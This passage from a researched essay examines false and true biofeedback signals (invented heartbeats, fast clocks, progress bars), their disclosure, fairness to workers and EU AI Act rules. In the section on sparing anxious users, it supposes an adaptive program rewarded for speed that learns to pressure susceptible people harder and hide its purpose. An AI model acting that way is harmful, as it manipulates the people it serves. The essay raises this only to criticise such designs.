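Pupil feedback is a simpler case of a true signal. *Through the eye to the brain*, by the researchers who developed the method, reports that people who saw their pupil size in real time were better than control participants at changing it at will. Their hearts also beat faster when they enlarged their pupils than when they shrank them. In a follow-up, *Modulating cortical excitability and cortical arousal by pupil self-regulation*, 23 of the 25 people recruited finished three days of training. In each session they tried 30 times to enlarge their pupils and 30 times to shrink them, using mental strategies the researchers had explained. This changed both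 their pupil size and an electrical marker of arousal in the cortex. Such training would not work if the signal's purpose were hidden, because people have to know what the signal means to practise with it.

It is less clear that a true signal helps people who have no instructions to use it. Kim, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback*, had 30 people watch frightening and amusing film clips while a wristband vibrated in time with their heartbeat, gave sham vibrations or stayed still. Nobody asked them to control their emotions. Before and after each clip, participants rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt. The researchers treated each pair of ratings as a point on a graph and measured emotional disturbance as the distance the point moved, so a shift of three units in pleasantness and four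 in arousal counted as five.

True feedback seemed to make frightening clips less disturbing, especially for people who pay attention to their bodies. But the effect was no longer significant once Kim and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The vibrations didn't detectably improve people's ability to count their heartbeats either. With only 30 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, so it is weak evidence both for and against one.

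### Invented heartbeats

In *BoostMeUp*, Costa, Guimbretière and colleagues (2019) developed a smartwatch system that uses a false signal. It taps the wearer's wrist with pulses that imitate a heart rate different from her own. Costa's short summary of the project, *Boostmeup*, reports an experiment in which 72 people took maths tests under high pressure. Those who felt slow pulses became less anxious, their heart-rate variability rose, and they did better. Fast pulses had the opposite effects.

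The experiment had no group without pulses, so we can be more certain that slow and fast pulses differ in effect than about how much either would help or harm someone compared with an ordinary watch. A wearer might also want to know what her watch is doing, because fast pulses from the same device can lower her score.

The design relies on people's tendency to take signals that resemble a heartbeat as their own, according to the summary, which doesn't cover what participants were told about the pulses. Kim and colleagues include BoostMeUp among systems that use "deceptive or non–real-time inputs", a description that could mean someone lied to the participants or just left them to draw the wrong conclusion.

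The deception is clearer in an experiment on Doppel, a wristband that produces a heartbeat-like vibration. In *The calming effect of a new wearable device*, Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues told people they would have to give a speech, which reliably makes people anxious. Everyone wore the band and was told that it was measuring their blood pressure. For one group, it vibrated more slowly than their resting heart rate. That group reported less anxiety than the others, and their skin conductance rose less. Four of the six authors had ties to the company that makes Doppel, which is a reason to want independent replication.

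Fast heartbeats seem to have the opposite effect. In the first of two experiments in *Increasing Heart Rate and Anxiety Level with Vibrotactile and Audio Presentation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), eight students did a stressful adding task with and without a vibration of 120 beats a minute on one wrist. With the vibration, their average heart rate was 84.2 beats a minute instead of 76.6, and their anxiety score was 38.3 instead of 32.1 on a scale from 20 to 80. The second experiment, with 12 people and a beat 30 per cent faster than their resting heart rate, also found increases.

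These effects are large for such small samples, and the first experiment compared the vibration only with no vibration. A buzz twice a second during mental arithmetic might be annoying whether or not it feels like a heartbeat. The students were slightly more anxious when the buzz was on their right hand, which they used for the task, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the vibration got in the way.

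The earlier results they review are mixed, particularly for slow beats. Zhou and colleagues found that a slow vibration changed heart-rate variability but not anxiety, and that a slow sound changed neither. Macdonald and Pollick found a slow heartbeat less calming than other vibrations modelled on nature. When Iodice and colleagues played heartbeat sounds to cyclists, a beat faster than their own made the ride feel harder, but a slower beat didn't make it feel easier. A false heartbeat may alarm people more easily than it calms them.

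### Whether people must believe the heartbeat is their own

Research on false heartbeats began with Stuart Valins in the 1960s. He showed men pictures of partly undressed women while playing recorded sounds that he told the men were their own heartbeats. According to *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*, a systematic review that covers 22 studies of heartbeat feedback, the men rated the pictures highest when the false heartbeat sped up, lower when it slowed down, and lowest when it stayed steady. A natural explanation is that they took any change in their heart rate as a sign that they liked the picture.

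Botto and colleagues later found the same order of ratings. Stern and colleagues also got the highest ratings with a faster heartbeat, but they got the lowest with a slower one. So a faster beat had the same effect in all three experiments, while the effect of a slower beat was inconsistent, much as in the wristband research.

If people have to interpret the beat as their own, then telling them that it is false should weaken the effect. *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency* reports two experiments that provide some support for this. In the first, people received false feedback about their heart before a painful stimulus, and their real hearts beat more slowly after fast feedback than after slow feedback. In the second, with 29 people, the signals changed pace in the same way but had nothing to do with the heart, and the researchers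 detected no difference. They could rule out only a difference larger than 0.57 standard deviations, so a modest effect might remain.

Also, the people in the second experiment received a signal that was not a heartbeat at all, rather than a heartbeat they had learned was false. Someone who knows that her watch is making up a pulse still feels something like a pulse, and might react to it anyway.

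The Doppel experiment suggests that she might. The vibration seems to have calmed people even though they had no reason to take it for their own heartbeat, since they thought the band was measuring blood pressure. Perhaps a slow rhythm is soothing in itself, as slow music is, while whether a rhythm alarms people depends more on what they think it means. This would fit both experiments, but they differed in too many other ways to establish it.

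Keio University (2021) suggests that differences in interoception, the ability to sense one's own body, could explain why artificial heartbeats have had conflicting effects, and that devices could adapt to these differences. Someone who can feel her real heart racing may be harder to convince with an artificial slow pulse, because she can partly tell that it is false.

Most of this research can't show what happens when people know the signal is false, because the researchers hid this from them. In *Modulation of Emotional Appraisal by False Physiological Feedback during fMRI*, researchers told 12 people that the tones they heard were their own heartbeats, needed only for measurement. None reported suspicion afterwards. *The influence of sham feedback on physiological processing during fear-driven stimulation* used a cover story about how people perceive their bodies, and sometimes showed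 sham pupil feedback on the screen. Cover stories make sense for studying belief, but they leave designers with little evidence about how the same devices would work if users knew the signal was false.

### A clock that runs at the wrong speed

A false clock is closer to the progress bar, because it changes how much time a person thinks she has. The Japanese paper *時計の表示時間速度制御による単純作業の処理速度向上手法* (伴, 櫻井 and colleagues, 2016) describes a virtual clock developed to make people do simple work more efficiently without being aware of it. Yuki Ban and his colleagues had presented the idea the year before, and Xu and Zhang cite their clock as having made people more productive.

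The software, *Mercurial Clock*, has settings for how long a displayed second lasts at normal, fast and slow speeds, and for when the speed changes. If a displayed second lasts 0.8 real seconds, an hour on the clock takes 48 minutes. Someone who paces herself entirely by the clock, finishing ten forms for every hour it shows, will finish 12.5 in a real hour. Few people would rely on a clock that much, but the example shows how a false clock could raise output without giving anyone a deadline.

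A person can also use a false clock on herself. Trend Hunter's *The Rubato Clock Alters Time* (2016) describes a clock that subtly speeds up when its owner switches it to "Productive Mode". She knows that the time is wrong and why, because she chose the setting. The clock is a good example of a false signal with a known purpose, though this description is not evidence that it works. Many people do something similar by setting a watch five minutes fast.

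Such a trick could still work after she learns about it if correcting the time takes effort. She can easily subtract five minutes from a watch that is always five minutes fast. A clock that keeps changing speed is harder to correct, so she might keep reacting to it even though she knows not to trust it.

### Truth and knowledge come apart

The table places these systems on the two scales.

| System | Is the signal true? | Does the person know what it is for? |
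| --- | --- | --- |
| Pupil feedback | Yes | Yes, because she uses it to practise |
| Heartbeat sound in the flight task | The loudness is, the beat isn't | Unclear |
| Kim and colleagues' true vibrations | Yes | Nobody asked her to use them to stay calm |
| Doppel in the experiment | No | No, she thinks it measures blood pressure |
| Doppel as a product | No | Yes |
| BoostMeUp | No | Unclear |
| Virtual clock in the laboratory | No | No |
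| Rubato clock | No | Yes |
| Xu and Zhang's progress bar | It counts seconds correctly, but there is no limit | Only partly |

Doppel appears twice because the purpose of its vibration can be hidden or known. Discover's *Can a Wristband Conquer Speech Anxiety* explains that owners of the $179 wristband set the beat themselves, a little slower than their heart rate, to calm their nerves. The participants in the experiment felt much the same vibration but had a false explanation for it.

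Whether a signal is true also depends on what the person thinks it shows. A slow vibration misrepresents her heart rate only if she thinks it shows her heart rate. If she set it herself, it is more like a metronome. The progress bar is an accurate timer, and it misleads her only if she thinks five seconds is a time limit. Designers can therefore sometimes remove a falsehood by explaining the signal, without changing it.

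The opposite case, a true signal with a hidden purpose, is easy to overlook. A call centre could show the number of waiting callers on a large screen and tell staff it was there for their information. If managers had put it up because they had found that it makes staff cut calls short, staff would have grounds to complain even if the number were always right, and checking the number would not reveal the problem.

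True signals can create a false impression if a program chooses which ones to show. Suppose someone takes four seconds on half of her sums and six on the rest, so she averages five. If the program shows her time only after the slow ones, she will see only sixes. Every number is correct, but she will probably think she is slower than she is and hurry. On Noggle's trickery account, this could be manipulation, just as a lie would be.

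A program could also use an accurate measurement without showing the person any signal. The Columbia researchers are exploring teams in which a robot receives a measurement of its human partner's arousal. The robot could then choose its own tasks to reduce her arousal. She might welcome this, but if nobody told her, she would have no way to find out.

A true signal is also not always better for the person than a false one. The experiments with invented heartbeats suggest that a fast beat makes people more anxious. If so, a watch that accurately reports a racing heart could make it race more. Kim and colleagues found some evidence that true feedback calms people instead, but it is too weak to rule this out. Someone prone to panic might reasonably prefer a slow beat she knows is invented.

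### What disclosure would achieve

One simple argument is that designers never have a good reason to hide what a signal is for. If the signal still works when people know its purpose, hiding the purpose is unnecessary, and if it stops working, the benefit depended on deceiving them. The first half of this argument is convincing, because a company that could get the same result openly has no excuse for a cover story.

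The second half needs more care, because a person can agree in advance to a signal that fools her. She might ask a friend to set her watch fast by an amount she doesn't know, or switch on a clock that speeds up at moments she can't predict. The effect might depend on her not knowing the true time just then, but she knows the purpose and chose the method. This is very different from the story about blood pressure, which nobody in the experiment had asked for. (A false story of that kind could also do harm outside the laboratory, if someone decided that her blood pressure must be fine because her wristband was monitoring it.)

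The program could therefore explain the purpose of the progress bars and its general policy at the start, without announcing each bar. Xu and Zhang think that people get used to bars they can predict, and this explanation would leave the timing unpredictable. It would also avoid interrupting her with reasons while she subtracts.

Disclosure probably reduces some effects without removing them, which makes the choice harder. A designer might say that a calming pulse works half as well when people know about it, so secrecy spares them some anxiety. But a woman who knows that the pulse is supposed to calm her can notice when it doesn't, and change the setting or take the watch off. If she doesn't know the watch is acting on her, she may blame the exam, or herself, for feeling worse.

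Trials of open-label placebos show that a treatment can still have an effect when people know what it is. Doctors give patients pills and tell them that the pills contain no active drug. In several trials, patients with conditions such as irritable bowel syndrome reported more relief than patients who got no pills. This is encouraging for devices that disclose what they do, but the doctors usually also explain that placebos can help, so the patients receive encouragement along with the truth. Patients who report their own symptoms may also want to please the doctor, which is less of a worry when the outcome is how many sums a person gets right.

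The evidence on the progress bar is only suggestive. Xu and Zhang's participants raced the bar without believing in the limit, but the trial had no group that did believe in it, and such a group might have sped up much more. The trial also didn't test what would happen if people learned that a program had been trained to use the bar to make them faster. Knowing this might weaken the effect, as the warnings did in Smith and colleagues' experiment, or make people resent the bar.

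### An experiment that would settle it for time pressure

To find out, researchers could give everyone one session of sums with bars and one without, in random order, and randomly assign people to different explanations:

- The first group hears only that a bar will sometimes appear.
- The second also hears that nothing happens when the bar fills.
- The third hears, in addition, that the bar is there to make people answer faster, and how the researchers decide when to show it.
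- The fourth hears all of this and also that some people find the bar helpful.

The researchers would not have to lie to the first group. They could ask its members afterwards what they thought the bar meant, and compare those who had believed there was a limit with those who had not. The fourth group is included because of the open-label placebos. If it did better than the third, encouragement would explain part of the effect, and designers could provide truthful encouragement.

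Every group should see the bars on the same timetable, perhaps one copied from what Xu and Zhang's agent typically did. If the agent responded to each person, it might show more bars to one group than another, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the extra bars. A fixed timetable is also easy to describe truthfully.

The trial would have to be larger than Xu and Zhang's. Going by the averages and spreads in that trial, researchers would need about 110 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference if a full explanation halved the agent's effect. To show that the explanation reduces the effect by less than a tenth of a second, assuming it doesn't reduce it at all, they would need about 275 in each group.

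They would also have to count errors, because slower decisions might be more accurate. In the earlier drift-diffusion example, the person who concentrated better under pressure was right 91 per cent of the time and took 0.57 seconds to decide. An explanation might leave her just as alert but persuade her not to settle for less evidence. Her threshold would then return from 0.9 to 1, and she would be right 93 per cent of the time and take 0.66 seconds, which is still faster than the 0.76 seconds she took without the bar. If they measured only speed, they would conclude that the explanation had removed about half of the benefit, although she had become more accurate.

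One session would not be enough, since people may race a new bar out of curiosity and then learn to ignore it. The researchers could bring everyone back each week for a couple of months and repeat the explanations each time. A hidden purpose may not stay hidden for that long, because people who use a program every day have time to work out what it is doing.

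## Whose goal does the score serve, and who can refuse?

A program can leave some users worse off even when it comes with a full explanation. Suppose ten people do sums with a progress bar after reading an honest account of how it works. Eight get faster by 0.4 seconds per sum, and two get slower by 0.2 seconds. The average gain is (8 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.2) / 10, or 0.28 seconds, so the system is a success by the usual standard. That gain is close to the 0.297 seconds that Xu and Zhang measured with their agent.

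### What anyone owes the other two

A defender of the system could say that nobody owes the two anything, because the bar was a good bet for everyone. Before the first session, each of the ten had an 80 per cent chance of gaining 0.4 seconds and a 20 per cent chance of losing 0.2, and most people would take that bet.

The argument works if chance decides who loses in each session, because nearly everyone would then come out ahead over a few weeks. But if the bar rattles the same two people every time, the harm to them soon becomes predictable, and the gains of the other eight don't make up for it.

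Who benefits from those gains depends on the setting. At home, each user keeps her own gain or loss. An employer with ten clerks receives the total, so the two losses only slightly reduce the firm's gain. The average is therefore a sensible measure of what the firm gets but a poor one of what the clerks get.

At the very least, the two should be able to find out that the bar slows them down and to stop using it. An off switch is easy to provide, but the slowdown is hard to detect. Response times vary so much from sum to sum that detecting a loss of 0.2 seconds would take about 800 sums with the bar and 800 without it, which is more than two hours of arithmetic. A program could collect this much data over a few weeks if it sometimes left the bar out at random.

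If pay depends on speed, the firm owes the two clerks more than information. When it pays bonuses for fast work and shows everyone the bar, it in effect cuts those two clerks' pay to raise its own output. It could compensate them from what it gains through the other eight.

### Why sparing the anxious means identifying them

It would be better to stop showing the bar to people it harms. To do that, a program has to estimate how each person reacts to pressure, using their response times, their mistakes or a questionnaire. But a shop could use the same estimates to decide which customers to hurry with a countdown.

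Exploitation doesn't require bad intentions either. Suppose the bar makes one woman faster but miserable. A program designed to protect her would leave the bar out, but one rewarded for speed would learn that she responds unusually well to pressure and apply more.

A program may need to know very little about someone to treat her differently. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained programs to choose how much help an AI system gives people with a decision. The programs adapt to people's need for cognition, or how much they enjoy thinking. The researchers measured this trait with four questions and split people into low and high groups. When people had to click to see the AI's advice, those in the high group were more than twice as keen to see it. A designer could use this finding to offer advice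 to people who wouldn't ask for it, but a dishonest seller could also use it to guess who won't click to read the terms.

Such estimates can also mislead. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) adapts AI help to how much each person over-relies on it. Its exploratory analysis suggests that people use the help differently depending on what kind they had before. People's responses to pressure could also depend on the pressure they had before. A program might classify a user as easily rattled when she is only on edge because it hurried her too much in the first week.

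Designers could reduce the risk of exploitation by keeping the estimate on the user's device and deleting it after each session. But a program that deletes the estimate after ten minutes will never detect a loss of 0.2 seconds, so protecting her from exploitation makes it harder to protect her from the bar. An off switch avoids part of this conflict, because she can use it without telling the program why. However, a record of who turns the bar off would identify people who dislike pressure, and an employer has no good reason to keep one.

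### Putting a price on anxiety

Xu and Zhang's agent gets its reward for speed alone. A designer could subtract a cost for anxiety:

reward = time saved − w × rise in anxiety

Time is measured in seconds per sum and anxiety in points on a seven-point scale, so the weight, w, is how many seconds per sum one point of anxiety is worth. Showing someone the bar increases the reward only if the time she saves per sum is greater than w times the rise in her anxiety.

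To see what the weight does, suppose that four of the eight people who get faster are calm, and the bar raises their anxiety by half a point. The other four are tense, and it raises theirs by 2 points. For the two people who get slower, it rises by 3 points. The table compares a program that must treat all ten alike with one that can decide for each person. (The numbers are invented.)

| w | Same rule for all: who gets the bar | Average time saved | Separate decisions: who gets the bar | Average time saved |
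| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | All ten | 0.28 s | The calm and the tense | 0.32 s |
| 0.1 | All ten | 0.28 s | The calm and the tense | 0.32 s |
| 0.3 | Nobody | 0 | The calm | 0.16 s |
| 1 | Nobody | 0 | Nobody | 0 |

A program that decides for each person will not hurry the two slower users, even if the weight w is zero, because hurrying them does not raise its score. The tense users save as much time as the calm users when hurried, so they look like successes in any data on speed, and the program will leave them alone only if w is above 0.2.

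Under this formula, a large enough gain in speed can justify any amount of anxiety. With a weight of 0.3, the program would raise someone's anxiety from the bottom of the scale to the top if that saved her two seconds per sum. A designer who finds this unacceptable could instead limit how much the program may raise anyone's anxiety, for example to one point.

In practice, asking people to rate their anxiety after every sum would annoy them, so the program might get only one rating per session. Buçinca and colleagues faced a similar problem with learning, which they could measure only in later tests. They credited each test result to the help the person had received earlier on the same topic. A designer could do the same with anxiety ratings.

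The right weight depends on how much someone minds being anxious and what she wants the speed for, so no experiment can determine it. In an app she uses for herself, she is the obvious person to set it. She may not know in advance how the bar will affect her, so the app should start with a cautious setting and let her change it.

At work, the firm benefits from the extra speed while the clerk suffers the anxiety, so a firm that sets the weight by itself has a reason to set it low, except to the extent that anxious clerks make mistakes or resign. This is a good reason for workers or their representatives to agree the weight with the employer. Krzysztof Gajos, a researcher on the adaptive-help project, told Harvard's engineering school that "as respectable engineers, we can optimize for human happiness". Even if engineers can do this, someone has to decide how much speed or accuracy to give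 up for happiness.

### Two systems with broader rewards

van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel, in *Balancing the Mental Load*, presented a system in 2026 that has a cost for overload in its reward. People play at defusing a bomb, and in each round an agent gives them between three and ten wires to remember. The agent can't observe how many wires someone is able to remember at that moment. It assigns a probability to each possible number and revises these after every right or wrong answer. It earns 100 points for matching her capacity, loses 10 for giving her too few wires and loses 50 for giving her too many.

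These numbers affect how cautious the agent is. Suppose it has narrowed her capacity down to five or six wires, and the probability of six is q. Its expected points for the current round are:

six wires: 100q − 50(1 − q)

five wires: 100(1 − q) − 10q

Six wires is the better choice only if q is above 0.58. If the penalty for overload were 200 points instead of 50, q would have to be above 0.73. The researchers chose the penalties, so they also decided how much risk of overload the players would face.

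They tested the system on 120 people over 12 rounds. Halfway through, they increased the stress with a red timer and a joint prize for being faster without losing accuracy. For a third of the participants, a simple rule added a wire after every right answer and removed one after two wrong answers in a row. The others had one of two versions of the agent and made significantly fewer mistakes, although the average number of wires did not differ significantly. With the version based only on published theory, people rated 59 per cent of rounds as difficult, compared with 66 per cent under the simple rule. That version also seemed to make people less sensitive to the added stress.

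The simple rule is a weak comparison, though, because given enough rounds, a rule like this makes the task harder until people are right only about 29 per cent of the time. The researchers' regression also implies that people with the theory-based version did worse than people with the simple rule for the first five rounds. In the first round, it implies they were right about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for people with the simple rule.

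The researchers adjusted the agent using data from earlier participants, but the second version was not significantly better than the first. This is a little discouraging if we hope that more data will make such systems fit people better. More encouragingly, the agent reduced mistakes using only data on whether answers were right or wrong, without body sensors.

Buçinca and colleagues included learning in the reward. Participants chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person, sometimes with advice from an AI system that was wrong in more than a quarter of cases. For each question, the program chose between giving no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request. Its reward was:

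reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without help

The researchers set λ to 0 for one program and to 1 for another. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the program trained for immediate accuracy led to more accurate decisions than any other kind of support. The program trained for learning produced significantly more learning than the accuracy program only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition.

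Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the program had too few good ways of helping people learn. The progress-bar agent would have a similar problem if its reward included anxiety. It can only show a bar or leave it out, so the anxiety term could train it to leave the bar out but not to reassure anyone.

### The same bar at home, at work and at school

A woman who installs a pacing app at home has chosen the app but may not have chosen the score it uses. The company might prefer average speed because it looks good in an advertisement, while she wants to understand fractions. The app could let her choose whether it scores speed, correct answers, or how well she does next week without the pacing bar. If none of these suits her, she can delete the app.

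At work, the score mostly serves the employer. If a bar shortened the time that clerks take over each form by 5.3 per cent, the average reduction in Xu and Zhang's trial, the firm would get about 5.6 per cent more forms completed in a day. Clerks on an hourly wage would gain nothing unless the firm shared the benefit. And if the firm kept updating the program's baseline to the latest average, the clerks' faster pace would become the minimum expected of them the next quarter.

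The two sides' interests can still overlap. A firm loses money when clerks make mistakes, and a bored clerk may be glad of something that helps her concentrate. Employers don't always want maximum speed. France's data protection authority reported in 2024 that the handheld scanners in Amazon's French warehouses flagged an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one. They also flagged breaks in scanning of ten minutes or more. So the system discouraged haste as well as idleness, although the employer was timing the workers in both cases.

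Employers have little reason to expect electronic monitoring to improve performance much. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples with more than 23,000 people, Daniel Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring had essentially no correlation with performance (−0.01) and a small positive correlation with stress (0.11). The meta-analysis covered monitoring, not hurrying people with an adaptive bar, which might increase both speed and stress more than monitoring does. The European Commission has also warned that continuous monitoring with wearable devices may increase stress at work.

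A school is supposed to act for the pupil, so its score should serve her. But schools also want good marks, and a bar that raises marks this term may not teach her anything. A better score would measure how well she does some weeks later without the bar, which would also show whether she was losing the ability to pace herself. The experiments by Buçinca and colleagues suggest that her later performance will be harder to improve than her marks today. If the bar is part of ordinary lessons, neither she nor her parents can easily decline it.

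### When it costs something to say no

Suppose the firm asks its clerks whether they want the bar, and promises not to punish refusal. Ten clerks each take five seconds per item. Eight accept and get down to 4.6 seconds, while the other two refuse and stay at five. The average falls to 4.68 seconds, which leaves the two who refused 0.32 seconds slower than average. If their manager compares clerks with each other, the eight have unintentionally put the two at a disadvantage for refusing.

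Asking each clerk separately therefore doesn't solve the problem. The firm could agree not to compare clerks who use the bar with those who don't, or it could negotiate the whole arrangement with the workforce. It would also help if managers couldn't see who had turned the bar off, and if clerks could change their minds later without giving a reason.

European data protection authorities advise that employees' consent to the use of their data is unlikely to be freely given, because few people can refuse their employer without worrying about the consequences. A clerk's "yes" still has some value, since she may want the bar, but her employer can't tell whether she agreed for that reason or to keep her job.

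An employer can still be right to impose some things that workers can't refuse. Builders have to wear hard hats, for example, and the rule is justified because the hats protect them. An employer who imposes a progress bar also needs a justification other than consent. Higher output alone seems too weak if the bar makes some workers anxious. The case would be stronger if the employer had tested whether the bar caused mistakes or distress, stopped using it for people it harmed, and shared the gains with workers.

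### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act prohibits a few uses of AI outright. Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
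3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The second condition could cover some pacing systems. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include "temporal manipulation", in which a system alters someone's perception of time and makes them impatient or dependent. A clock that secretly runs fast fits this well. A hidden policy for showing a progress bar might also count, even though the bar itself is visible, because the Commission also describes subliminal techniques as ones that leave people unaware of how an influence works or how it affects their decisions.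 Lack of intent would not exempt the designers, because the ban extends to systems that learn manipulative techniques by themselves.

The ban can also cover influences that people notice but can't control or resist. This probably doesn't apply to Xu and Zhang's participants, who could have ignored the bar without penalty.

The test of impaired decision-making is harder to meet. According to the Commission, a system meets it only by substantially reducing someone's ability to make informed and autonomous decisions. A bar that hurries her through a subtraction is unlikely to do that, but the same bar above a loan agreement might if it made her sign before she understood the interest rate. The Commission adds that an informed decision can require knowing how the system may affect one's behaviour, which gives firms a legal reason to explain the bar.

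Authorities should normally judge the effect on an "average" individual in the group that the system targets, a standard the Commission takes from consumer law. Among the ten people doing sums, this standard would overlook the two whom the bar harms. But the Commission also lets authorities consider specific individuals when the average is a poor guide, for instance because the manipulation is highly personalised. So the more closely a program adapts to each user, the stronger the case for examining its effect on individuals like those two.

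The requirement to show significant harm is probably the biggest obstacle to applying the ban to progress bars. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it builds up over time. Temporary discomfort is not enough, so a session of mental arithmetic is very unlikely to qualify, though years of pressure that made clerks ill might.

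Because its ban requires harm, the Act permits some influences that many philosophers would call manipulative. For example, the Commission considers it lawful for a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. Nor does it regard a system that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language as manipulative if learners know about this and freely consent. A pacing app that someone chose for herself could meet the same standard.

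For schools, Article 5(1)(b) may matter more. It bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban can apply even if the system doesn't impair an informed decision, since children are less able to make such decisions. But it requires significant harm, and the Commission says it generally doesn't cover AI systems that support children's learning.

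### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this ban (Global Workplace Law & Policy, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, 2025). The Act limits the ban to these two settings because of the imbalance of power in them. Someone may choose to use a language app that recognises her emotions, but a school may not require her to use it.

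The Commission reads the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike EU data protection law, it doesn't require that the data could identify the person. The Commission's examples include faces, heartbeats and the way someone types, but not what they write.

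It is unclear whether response times count as biometric data, but they probably don't. The case for counting them is that they record when someone pressed a key, and typing rhythm is much the same information in finer detail. But the Commission describes behavioural biometrics as distinctive features of how a person moves, and the time someone takes over a sum mostly reflects how long they spent thinking. One number per sum seems more like an ordinary work record than a record of how someone types. That argument would be much weaker for a program that also analysed the rhythm or force of keystrokes.

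For Xu and Zhang's agent, the answer may not matter, because the agent never infers an emotion. In the Commission's example about online exams, a university may use eye-tracking software to check where students are looking, but not if the software also detects "emotional arousal and anxiousness". A system that makes people anxious without estimating their anxiety therefore seems to escape the ban.

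A neural network might represent a user's anxiety internally even if none of its outputs is labelled "anxiety". If researchers showed that a program did this using biometric data, a regulator might have a case. Xu and Zhang's agent is unlikely to do this, because it learned from a simulated person who had no anxiety to detect.

Awkwardly, the ban stops an employer from using a bar whose reward penalizes anxiety, so that it eases off when a clerk's pulse or voice suggests she is anxious, though the employer may be free to use one designed only for speed. The Commission says the medical exception does not cover general monitoring of stress, or even systems meant to detect burnout. An employer may measure anxiety only where it creates a specific danger, such as around dangerous machines, and may not use the results to judge anyone's performance.

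The ban also treats low and high arousal differently. The Act classes fatigue as a physical state, so a system may detect that a driver is drowsy. If the same sensor detected that she was anxious, it would be inferring an emotion. A headset designed to keep workers at a middle level of arousal could therefore lawfully detect drowsiness but not anxiety.

There is still a good reason for the ban. An employer who knows which clerks are easily rattled could use this to spare them, but also to press them harder or decide whom to dismiss. The ban stops employers from learning this through biometric sensors, but they can still be considerate by asking clerks how they feel, counting mistakes and providing an off switch. They could also use something like van Sinttruije and colleagues' agent, which limits overload without estimating emotions.

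Uğuz (2025) argues in *To Regulate or to Be Regulated* that EU law still leaves gaps. Data protection law covers information about emotions only if it counts as personal data, and does not always give such information the stronger protection reserved for sensitive categories. The first gap matters less for a program linked to a clerk's work account, since data about a known employee is clearly personal. But her employer might still be able to keep a record of her stress ratings under the ordinary rules for personal data.

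Later changes to the Act barely change this analysis. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, added prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026 and that the 2025 guidelines don't cover. These concern AI systems that create fake nude images or child sexual abuse material, not pacing or emotions. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. That delay matters for pacing at work because high-risk systems include those that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. An employer whose progress bar falls outside both bans may still have to meet those duties once they apply.

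A separate EU directive gives more protection to people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. It forbids platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data about workers' emotional or psychological state, whether or not the data is biometric. It also forbids using these systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers. A rider could therefore object to a progress bar because it hurried her too much, without having to show that it had manipulated her or detected her emotions.
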